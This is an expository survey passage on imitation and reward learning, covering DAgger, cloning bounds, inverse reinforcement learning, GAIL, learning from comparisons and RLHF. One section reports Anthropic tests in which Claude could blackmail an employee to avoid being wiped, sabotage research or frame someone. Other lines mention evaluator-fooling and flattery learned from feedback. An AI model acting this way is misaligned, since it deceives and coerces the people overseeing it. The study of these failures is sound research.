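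However, people find this kind of teaching awkward. A driver normally steers by watching how the car responds, but in DAgger the learner may be steering while the teacher says what should have happened. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that when control switches constantly between the two, the system can oscillate, which makes it hard to give good corrections. Many later systems rely on interventions instead.

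### When cloning avoids the penalty

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning does not always incur the T²ε penalty, which for years had suggested that it was a poor choice for long tasks. The average error rate ε doesn't show how mistakes are distributed across runs. For example, two learners might both disagree with the teacher on 1% of steps over 100-step runs. The first has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step, so it makes at least one mistake in 63% of runs. The second makes all its mistakes in the same 1% of runs. Even if one mistake ruins a whole run, the second learner loses an average of only 1 step per run.

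Foster and colleagues therefore looked at the chance that a learner ever departs from the teacher during a run. This chance is the same whether the learner or the teacher is in control, because their paths are identical until the first disagreement. If R is the highest possible return, the learner's expected loss is at most R times this chance. They proved that minimising the log loss drives the chance down as the number of demonstrations n grows. For a teacher who always acts the same way in the same state, the resulting guarantee is

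loss of return ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The bound does not include the length of the task. If each run either succeeds or fails (R = 1) and there are a million candidate policies, 1,400 demonstrations are enough to bring the learner's success rate within 10 percentage points of the teacher's with 95% confidence, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

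If every step earns a reward, R grows with T, so the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². In general, no interactive method can improve on this. Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and longer tasks did not noticeably increase the learner's shortfall. The shortfall increased with length in a task that required the learner to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complicated policy.

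The result assumes that the learner's candidate policies include the teacher's own. If they don't, the penalty for long tasks can return. This probably explains why cloning failed in the go-kart test, where a linear formula applied to a tiny image had to imitate a human driver. The result also assumes that the learner uses the same policy at every step. If it needs a separate one for each step, |Π| grows so quickly with T that querying the teacher can help again. A teacher who varies their actions at random can also bring back the T² dependence when every step earns a reward, and querying does not remove it in the worst case.

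Foster and colleagues expect that querying the teacher will often help in practice, for reasons that earlier theory left out. In one of their examples, the teacher's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but any first move is easy to correct on the second. A cloning method has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can get by with learning the correction.

Slips by the teacher are another reason to query. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a teacher who usually takes the right action but, with probability η at each step, chooses from some other distribution. The learner tries to match the teacher without the slips. With recorded demonstrations alone, the number needed can grow like 1/(1 − η)ᵀ for demonstrations of T steps. If η is 0.2, only about one in 5 billion demonstrations of 100 steps is free of slips, so the data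 contain almost no examples of later steps that follow a correct start. When the teacher labels the learner's own states, a slip spoils one label but doesn't affect the rest of the run, and the number of runs needed grows only polynomially with T. Both results assume that the learner knows how the slips occur. For unknown slips, the paper gives a similar guarantee only if the teacher would otherwise always take the same action and the slips are neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one wrong action.

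*Learning When to Stop* (2026) presents a related extension for environments that change after training, where the learner may stop instead of continuing in unfamiliar conditions.

### Steering angles are never exactly right

The guarantee for the log loss depends on runs in which the learner matches the teacher at every step. Such matches are realistic for words or chess moves, but no learner reproduces a steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small differences from the teacher can grow exponentially, even in a system so stable that the effects of any disturbance soon die out.

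They constructed tasks in which the extra cost is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The proof uses two possible worlds with different physics, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations don't show which world the learner is in. A policy that imitates the expert closely enough must amplify small errors in at least one of the worlds. The result applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations, including those that first infer a reward, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, chooses each action from the current state, and has at most a fixed amount of random noise.

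These conditions suggest ways to avoid the problem. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which may be why Pomerleau's shifted images helped so much. The proof also may not apply to policies that have more complicated randomness or commit to several actions at a time. But Simchowitz and colleagues showed that if the system itself is unstable, no method can guarantee success from demonstrations alone. Rounding each action to one of a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors may also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses how to control them.

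Action chunking, in which a robot commits to several actions at a time, is now standard in robotics. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared it with predicting one action from the current camera image. On 90 simulated household tasks, chunking raised the average success rate from 68.9% to 89.2%. The common explanation is that the robot makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. To test this, Lazzati and colleagues had a robot decide at every step but use an image from several steps earlier. It succeeded 94.0% of the time, even though it made as many decisions as the robot using the current image.

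An older image helps because the camera took it before the robot had drifted as far, so it looks more like the demonstrations. On harder tasks, a fixed delay worked less well than chunking. When the robot had to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it, the success rate was 28.0% with the current image, 51.6% with the best fixed delay and 75.2% with chunking. Choosing a delay at random for each step gave a success rate of 71.8%, which suggests that chunking also works by combining several imperfect predictions.

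### What the teacher's actions leave out

Some of the teacher's reasons for acting may be missing from the learner's inputs. Lazzati and colleagues found that people demonstrating how to open a drawer paused at the handle, perhaps to make sure the gripper had a firm hold. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a learner with only the current image can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end. It learns to wait or move, each with some probability, and may pull before it has a grip. The delayed image solved this problem because it contained a clue to how long the robot had been waiting.

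Changing the delay cannot help if the learner's sensors never pick up the information the teacher acts on. For example, a driver may brake because of a siren, but a learner with only a camera cannot predict the braking. Asking the driver to label more of the states the learner reaches would not supply the sound, though it can still teach the learner to handle the consequences of missing it. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared several demonstrators and found that DAgger brought substantial gains mainly when the demonstrator had full information about the problem.

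The opposite difficulty, called causal confusion, arises when the learner has an input that correlates with the right action but isn't the reason for it. For example, a learner might receive the previous steering command as an input. People usually keep steering as they did a fraction of a second earlier, so "repeat the last command" predicts the demonstrations very well. On the road, a learner that followed this rule would carry on straight into the first bend. Its error rate on the recordings would still be low, because bends begin on only a small share of steps.

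Pomerleau faced a similar shortcut in the first ALVINN. Besides steering, the network output an estimate of whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and it received that estimate as an input with the next image. The correct answer rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could have scored well by copying its previous estimate and ignoring the camera. Pomerleau fed in random values early in training, which made copying useless until the network had learned to estimate the brightness from the image. This worked because Pomerleau knew which input was the shortcut. If the shortcut is unknown, DAgger can help expose it, because a learner that drives straight into a bend will soon collect labels showing that the teacher would have turned.

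Cloning also gives the learner no reason to do better than its teacher. A learner trained on a driver who always brakes late will also brake late, because copying the habit minimizes the loss. All the guarantees above compare the learner with its teacher, and Foster and colleagues point out that the teacher may perform poorly. Random errors are an exception, because a learner can average them out. Sriraman and colleagues trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, using a teacher that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each step and produced only noise after its first error. Cloning the teacher's recorded answers taught the learner nothing. A method that queried the teacher on the learner's own attempts and allowed for the noise reached perfect accuracy. Two existing query methods that did not separate the noise from the answer also failed, so querying the teacher on the learner's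 own attempts was not enough.

A learner needs some measure of success besides the teacher's actions to outdo a teacher whose mistakes are consistent. This measure can be the task reward, a teacher's judgements or a reward inferred from what the teacher was trying to do. Most of the people who taught Deep TAMER to bowl trained a learner that played better than they did, which a copy of their play would be unlikely to do.

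### What good examples teach a language model

Fine-tuning a language model on examples of good answers is also behavioural cloning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far the copied behaviour carries over to new situations, using Claude, a family of language models made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The tests placed the model in fictional situations where it could advance its goal by doing something wrong. In one, it worked as an email assistant and could threaten to reveal an employee's affair in order to avoid being wiped. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

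Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious approach, which was to train on similar situations. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of them, kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these. Then they generated new answers with instructions to consider matters such as honesty, rules and human authority, and removed the instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it explained why more often in the second.

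They also tried a different kind of example, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice but has no wrongdoing of its own to resist. This table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests.

| Examples used for training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar situations, right action (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar situations, right action with better reasoning (about 30 million) | 3% |
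| The same, with more examples (85 million) | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users (3 million) | About 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on the advice examples matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and led to better results on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on situations close to the test suppressed the tested behaviour without a comparable improvement elsewhere. A developer who trains on near-copies of a test may therefore lose a useful warning sign while the underlying problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

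The last row of the table shows that the advice hardly helped without the final rewrite, in which a model revised each piece to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. So the quality of the reasoning mattered at least as much as the use of a different kind of situation. This fits the earlier problem of missing reasons. A van driver's demonstrations contain only steering angles, but a written answer can include the reasons behind it, which the learner then copies too.

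Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. These texts were not formatted as conversations to imitate, and the stories did not target the test situations. In a separate experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories mattered and do not fully understand why documents worked better than the same material rewritten as conversations.

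All these results come from one company's tests of its own models, mostly the small and medium-sized ones. Copied behaviour also seemed to depend on who the model was meant to be. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

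## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

A program can use demonstrations or comparisons to infer what the teacher wants, express that as a reward, and train the learner on the reward by trial and error rather than having it copy the teacher's actions.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formulated this problem for Markov decision processes in which the observed behaviour is optimal. A reward can be more useful than a copied policy because it often carries over to new situations. For example, a reward for staying in the lane and avoiding collisions applies on most roads, including those where repeating a recorded sequence of steering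 angles would fail.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Any method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the possible rewards.

The most influential rule is maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The designer lists features that might matter to the teacher, such as the length of a route or the number of turns. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the method as a search for a probability distribution that has the same average features as the demonstrations and is otherwise as spread out as possible. For tasks without randomness, this gives each trajectory τ (a complete sequence of states and actions) the probability

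P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the trajectory's return and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a driver has three ways home with returns of 2, 1 and 0, the formula predicts that the driver will take them on 67%, 24% and 9% of trips. The teacher is therefore a little unreliable, and expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

The program infers the reward from a driver's trips. It guesses a weight for each feature, works out how a driver with those weights would behave, and compares that driver's average features with the real driver's. Then it raises the weights of features that appear more often in the real driver's trips, and repeats. The method is slow because each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

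When a task involves chance, a lucky outcome can look like the result of a good choice. A later version, maximum causal entropy, therefore applies the exponential rule to each decision, using the expected value of each action. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the two versions are equivalent when the environment is deterministic.

### Adversarial imitation

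If the only aim is to behave like the teacher, inferring a reward may be unnecessary. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) considered a program that infers a reward by maximum causal entropy and then trains a learner on it. They proved that, with no restriction on the reward, the learner visits each state-action pair exactly as often as the teacher does. They therefore designed a method, GAIL, that trains the learner to match those frequencies directly.

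GAIL trains two neural networks, the learner and a discriminator D, against each other. D estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner, not the teacher. The learner's reward is −log D(s, a), so it receives 0.22 when D(s, a) is 0.8 and 1.61 when D(s, a) is 0.2. As the learner becomes more like the teacher, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trained programs as teachers. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the teacher's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the teacher scores 100%. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the teacher with every amount of demonstration data tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task. GAIL also required interaction with the simulated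 environment during training, about as much as the teachers had needed to learn from the true reward.

GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning but produces only a policy, because its discriminator's output isn't a usable description of what the teacher wants. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that when the imitation is perfect, the discriminator can't distinguish the learner from the teacher. It outputs 0.5 for everything, so every action earns the same reward of 0.69, and a new learner trained on that reward would have no reason to prefer any action.

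### Why behaviour never fixes one reward

Even a perfect record of the teacher's behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Adding differences of potentials to a reward does not change how policies rank, so a teacher who wanted the original reward and one who wanted the shaped version would act identically. The same holds for teachers who make mistakes, provided the mistakes depend only on the advantages, which the added potentials do not change.

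In the four-cell row, for instance, suitable potentials turn the reward into one that only penalises moves to the left. Someone watching a teacher who always moves right can't tell whether the teacher wants to reach the goal or dislikes moving left.

The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose an engineer rewires the controls so that the button marked "right" moves the learner left. A reward for reaching the goal still leads the learner there. But if the inferred reward is a score for each button, the learner keeps pressing "right" and never leaves cell 1. Fu and colleagues show that the simplest adversarial method for inferring rewards has this fault, because the reward it learns is the teacher's advantage.

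Their remedy is to split the learned function in two:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part with h absorbs any difference of potentials, leaving g as the reward. They proved that g matches the true reward, up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. In their experiments, rewards learned this way transferred to altered environments much better than those from earlier methods. When the environment stayed the same, the method imitated about as well as GAIL. But the proof relies heavily on the assumption about the true reward, which fails for a teacher who cares how the learner acts as well as where it ends up, such as a nurse who wants a robot to be gentle.

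Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much uncertainty about the reward remains even with unlimited data of each kind, and when that uncertainty does harm. The table gives their main results for a learner that stays in the environment where the data came from.

| Unlimited data | What stays unknown about the reward | Enough to find the best policy? |
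|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect teacher | Anything that leaves the best actions unchanged | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a teacher with exponential noise | Differences of potentials, and how a move's average reward divides among its possible outcomes | Yes |
| Comparisons with exponential noise, between clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Comparisons without noise | The scale, and in some tasks everything except the order of the rewards | Not always |

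A teacher whose mistakes follow the exponential rule reveals more about the reward than a perfect teacher, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how much worse one action is than another. A perfect teacher shows only which action is best. Perfectly reliable comparisons similarly show the order of outcomes but not how far apart they are. Suppose a task offers a choice between a certain reward of 5 and a coin flip between 0 and some larger prize. A teacher who ranks the prize above 5 and 5 above 0 might value the prize at 8, which makes the coin flip worth 4 on average, or at 20, which makes it worth 10. The agent can't tell from the ranking which option to take.

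The uncertainty about outcomes is harmless until the environment changes. For example, a robot crossing a floor might slip 20% of the time, with a true reward of 0 for a clean crossing and −5 for a slip, which averages −1. A reward of −5 for a clean crossing and +15 for a slip has the same average, so it explains the teacher's behaviour equally well. On a wetter floor where the robot slips 60% of the time, the true average is −3, but the other reward averages +7 and would lead the robot to seek out wet floors. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any action whose possible results have changed, the inferred average reward could take any value. Their result applies only when rewards depend on where a move ends, and the method of Fu and colleagues assumes they do not.

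More demonstrations in the same environment can't remove such ambiguities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations of behavior under the same reward, but with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, can remove them if the teacher follows the maximum-entropy model. Researchers can't set a person's discount factor, so changing the environment is more practical.

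### What the learner must assume about the teacher

All of these results assume that the teacher is perfect or makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward into behaviour. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

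A teacher who always walks to the goal might want to be there and plan well, might hate the goal and choose the worst action every time, or might want nothing and walk that way out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. Whatever policy the learner then adopts, its loss under at least one of the possible rewards is at least half the greatest possible loss.

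Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. A program that describes a real person's wishes and biases separately would be complicated, while the habit explanation needs only a description of the behaviour. The explanation with everything reversed is about as simple as the true one, since it adds only two minus signs. This argument is partly informal because the length of a description depends on the programming language, but only a strange language would make the reversed version much longer.

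People infer each other's wishes all the time, so the problem isn't hopeless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this ability to shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and say that a program needs some of them built in. The exponential rule is one such assumption, but it fails for mistakes that follow a pattern. The program treats occasional late braking as noise, but if a driver brakes late at every junction, it infers that the driver prefers to, and the learner will brake late too. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore outperform a teacher whose mistakes are random, but a consistent mistake becomes part of the reward unless the designer has anticipated it.

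### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to perform. Most people could not steer a one-legged robot through a backflip but could tell which of two attempts looked more like one. In learning from comparisons, the teacher watches two short clips and picks the better one, and the program fits a reward model to these choices.

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model's predictions add up to R₁ over the first clip and R₂ over the second, the probability that the teacher prefers the first is

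P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For totals of 3 and 1, this is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. Only the difference of 2 matters, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. The program adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P for the clip the teacher chose. Here the loss is 0.13 if the teacher picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the model much more.

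When the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally and leaves P unchanged, so the choices can't determine the constant. In a task that ends, adding a constant can change the best policy. If the reward model for the four-cell row were too high by 15 on every move, a learner that wandered forever would collect 14/(1 − 0.9) = 140, while one that stepped from cell 4 into the goal would collect only 115. The noisy comparisons in the table avoid this problem because they include clips of different lengths.

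### The 2017 experiments with robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this approach work with large neural networks. The agent learned from the reward model's predictions while people compared clips of its recent behaviour and the program retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare each pair. The program prioritised pairs on which several separately trained reward models disagreed, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

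| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | As good as the true reward or better on some, far short on others |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars in a game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

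The researchers made the comparisons for the last three behaviours, which had no existing reward. The backflip took less than an hour of a person's time. For most of the other tasks, contractors made the comparisons with only a sentence or two describing the goal. People judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. The robot results with human feedback come from a single training run per task, so small differences between tasks mean little.

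In two cases, human judgement was more useful than the original reward. In the racing game Enduro, a learner that explores at random seldom overtakes another car and so seldom scores. The contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, which brought the learner close to scoring. For a four-legged robot, they were asked to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this worked better than the original reward's bonus for staying upright. In the game Q*bert, the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

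Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a learner that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so its rallies went on endlessly. Because the early clips came from an unskilled learner, the reward model was unreliable for better play. This is the same distribution shift that affects cloning, except that the errors are in the reward model rather than the policy. The remedy, similar to DAgger's, is for people to keep judging the learner's current behaviour.

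They dealt with the unknown constant by shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also removed early endings from the tasks, because a game that stops when the player dies reveals that dying is bad. As a side effect, the learner couldn't gain or lose by changing how long an episode lasted.

### How language model training uses both

The standard way to turn a language model into an assistant, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, combines demonstrations with comparisons.

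1. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. This is behavioural cloning, usually called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produces several answers to each new prompt, people rank them, and a reward model learns from the rankings by the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The model practises answering prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers with high predicted scores more probable.

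It makes sense to start with cloning because comparisons only help if some of the model's answers are worth choosing. Cloning gets the model to that point, and comparisons can then take it beyond what the demonstrators could produce.

In the last step, the model usually maximises

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model after fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π₀. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as probable as it was after fine-tuning, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. It keeps the model close to the kind of answer on which the reward model learned to predict people's choices.

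This formula contains no task reward. The policy-invariance theorem gives conditions under which a designer can add to a task reward R without changing the optimal policy, but here the program never receives R, the true quality of the answer. It receives only r, a prediction of what people would choose. One could write r as R plus an error, but the theorem would then cover only errors that are differences of potentials. If the prompt x is the state and the whole answer is a single action that ends the episode, such a difference is −Φ(x), which is the same for every answer to the same prompt.

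Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't detect that error, but it does no harm. Errors that favour one answer over another can do harm. If two answers have true qualities of 5 and 4, and the reward model adds 2 points to the worse one because it is longer, training will favour the worse answer, and more training will strengthen that preference. People's own errors enter r in the same way, as when a simulated robot hand fooled its evaluators or a language model learned to flatter its users. The penalty limits how far the model can exploit such errors, but also how far it can improve.

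### Replacing the human judge

People no longer have to supply every judgement in this sequence. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that human feedback is hard to collect at scale and that feedback from AI models, under limited human guidance, can make training far more efficient. Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced a version of this called constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers according to a list of written principles and a reward model learns from its choices. People write the principles instead of making thousands of separate judgements.

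By 2026, AI models were also helping to produce demonstrations, as in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments on Claude. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, a vision-language model made the comparisons, as contractors had for Christiano and colleagues. Its judgements were poor, but they were used only as a potential for reward shaping, so they couldn't change the agent's goal. When a reward model supplies the whole reward, its errors can change the goal.

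Other tasks need no judge because a program can check the result. It can compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, run code against tests, or detect that a chore is finished, as in the text-based worlds of Zhao and colleagues. A checkable reward is a task reward in the full sense, so the invariance theorem applies again to any potential a designer adds to it. People still have to write the checks, and a model can pass a badly written test without solving the problem.

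These 2026 systems show that AI judges, written principles and automatic checks can each take over work that people used to do, but they don't show what share of the feedback in commercial training still comes from people. These methods have replaced less human feedback where success is hard to define and the agent has to learn a person's opinion, as when a robot must move around its owner in a way the owner finds comfortable.

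### What a demonstration and a comparison each reveal

In the earlier garden example, the path is the best route to the house, the lawn is second and the flower bed is worst. One demonstration of the path shows that it is better than both other routes, while one comparison ranks only two routes. But a perfect teacher always demonstrates the path, so the learner never finds out that the lawn is better than the flower bed. A single comparison of those two can show this, which matters if the path is closed.

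Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found the same pattern when they measured how much each kind of feedback narrows the set of possible rewards in a small task. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set, because each one implies that the teacher's action was at least as good as every alternative at every step. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. The analysis assumes a perfectly rational teacher and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The gap may be smaller with noisy teachers, because their mistakes also give information about routes that a perfect teacher never takes.

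Larian and colleagues also proved that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their program first picks environments that rule out different rewards, then picks the feedback to give in each. Learners taught this way did better in unfamiliar environments than learners that received the same amount of feedback spread evenly. The program must be given the correct reward to make these choices, so it shows what an ideal teacher could do, which a person might only approximate.

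Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. For each kind, they trained a reward model on about 10,000 examples and then trained learners on that model. The two kinds of group feedback generally worked best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons, the standard choice, had no general advantage.

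A program generated all this feedback from the true reward, which makes the descriptions in particular look better than they should. Each description gave the average true reward of a cluster of similar situations, and it is hard to see how a person could supply 10,000 of those. When Metz and colleagues added random errors, descriptions held up best, while ratings and comparisons suffered more. Real people's errors are messier than this simulated noise.

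A designer has to train a learner on a learned reward to find out whether it works, because agreement with the true reward can be misleading. In the four-legged robot task, the learned rewards agreed closely with the true reward, but the learners trained on them did poorly. In the humanoid task, agreement was low, especially for rewards learned from demonstrations, yet the learners came close to expert performance. This could happen because two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping can look unrelated step by step and still have the same best policy, while a reward that is right almost everywhere can be wrong in the few places that a learner will exploit. Metz and colleagues didn't establish which explanation applied.

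Combining the kinds of feedback had limited benefit. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six reward models, with and without giving more weight to the more certain ones. In one running task the average matched the best single kind, but in a walking task it did no better than a typical one, and sometimes worse. Skalse and colleagues offer a possible reason. Combining two sources reduces uncertainty about the reward only if they leave different things unknown, and within one environment most of the common sources leave similar things unknown. A poor reward model can also make the average less accurate than a good model's predictions alone.

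There are still practical reasons to combine demonstrations and comparisons. Skalse and colleagues point out that only experts may be able to demonstrate a task, while many more of the people it affects can compare results. Demonstrations can also give the learner some initial training before anyone makes comparisons. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Ibarz and colleagues extended the Atari experiments in this way in 2018. They first trained the learner on human play, then added the same play to the comparisons, assuming that a person's clip is always better than the learner's. This provides comparisons with little extra human effort while the learner is a beginner, but it mislabels the learner's better clips as worse once the learner outplays the person.

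## Combining demonstrations, interventions and trial and error

A learner that combines demonstrations with practice can start quickly and still surpass its teacher. Practice alone can fail completely when rewards are rare. The Atari game Pitfall is an extreme case, because many moves lose points and few earn any. No learning program had scored above zero on it until Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained one partly on recordings of a person playing.

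### Keeping demonstrations in memory

The simplest way to add demonstrations is to put them in the memory that a Q-learner uses for experience replay. DQfD, a program by Hester and colleagues, does this and never deletes the demonstrations. When the memory is full, new moves replace the learner's own oldest moves.

Storing the demonstrations is not enough, because they usually contain only one action for each state. The data hold no evidence about the other actions, yet each Q-learning update uses the highest estimate in the next state. If the neural network happens to overrate an action that nobody tried, the updates spread the error to earlier states. DQfD therefore adds a margin loss for every demonstrated state:

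loss = max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_T)

Here a_T is the teacher's action, the maximum is over all actions a, and m(a) is 0 for the teacher's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the teacher moved right from cell 2 of the four-cell row, and the network's estimates are 5 for "right" and 4.5 for "left". The larger of 5 and 4.5 + 0.8 is 5.3, so the loss is 5.3 − 5 = 0.3. Training pushes the two estimates apart until "right" leads by 0.8 and the loss is zero.

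The program first trains on the demonstrations alone, using both this margin loss and the ordinary Q-learning error. The margin loss makes it imitate the teacher, and the Q-learning error keeps the estimates for successive states consistent, so that later practice can improve them. Once practice begins, the margin loss applies only to the demonstrations.

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, each of which a person had played between three and twelve times. In 41 games, it did better over the first million steps than the same kind of learner without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best demonstration in 14 games, while pure imitation did worse than the person in all 42. Filling the memory with demonstrations without using the margin loss worked much less well in the two games where they tried it.

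In the other 28 games, DQfD never beat the best demonstration. Some of those games are hard for any program, but the margin loss may also limit learning. It applies throughout training, so if the demonstrator chose a poor action, it keeps pushing that action's estimated value above those of better ones. It also corrects only one competing action at a time, which is slow when there are thousands. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version that penalises every action within the margin, and reports that it considerably outperformed DQfD on block-building tasks.

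### Turning demonstrations into a potential

Brys and colleagues proposed in 2015 to use demonstrations for reward shaping instead. Their potential measures how closely a state and action resemble something the teacher did:

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−d²/2)

The maximum is over all demonstrated states in which the teacher took action a, and d is the distance from s to each of these states, in units the designer chooses. If the teacher never took the action, its potential is 0. For example, if a teacher demonstrates moving right from cells 1 and 2 only, and distance is measured in cells, the potential of "right" is 1 in both of those cells, 0.61 in cell 3 and 0.14 in cell 4. The potential of "left" is 0 everywhere. The demonstrations therefore also give the agent some guidance in nearby states.

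Because the potential depends on the action, the learner has to add it back before comparing actions. A bad demonstration then slows learning but does not change the best policy, whereas a permanent margin loss can leave the learner with a worse policy. The method needs a sensible measure of distance between states. This is easy to define for the angle of a pole or the speed of a cart but harder for camera images, because two images can look almost identical when one shows a plug in its socket and the other shows it a millimetre to the side.

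### Cloning first and practising afterwards

A third approach trains a starting policy with behavioural cloning, then improves it with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, the program that defeated a top human player at Go, first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million examples and then improved by playing against itself. Language model training follows the same order.

This works best when cloning produces a policy that is already fairly good. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of combining demonstrations with practice on real robot arms. The table gives success rates on three tasks. Every method had 200 demonstrations except the last, which had 20 to 30 and a person who could take over during training.

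| Method | Inserting a memory card | Fitting a car dashboard panel | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Learning a correction to the cloned policy | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Choosing between cloned and learned actions | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| Practising while staying close to the demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| Demonstrations in memory | 48% | 0% | 100% |
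| Demonstrations in memory, plus interventions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

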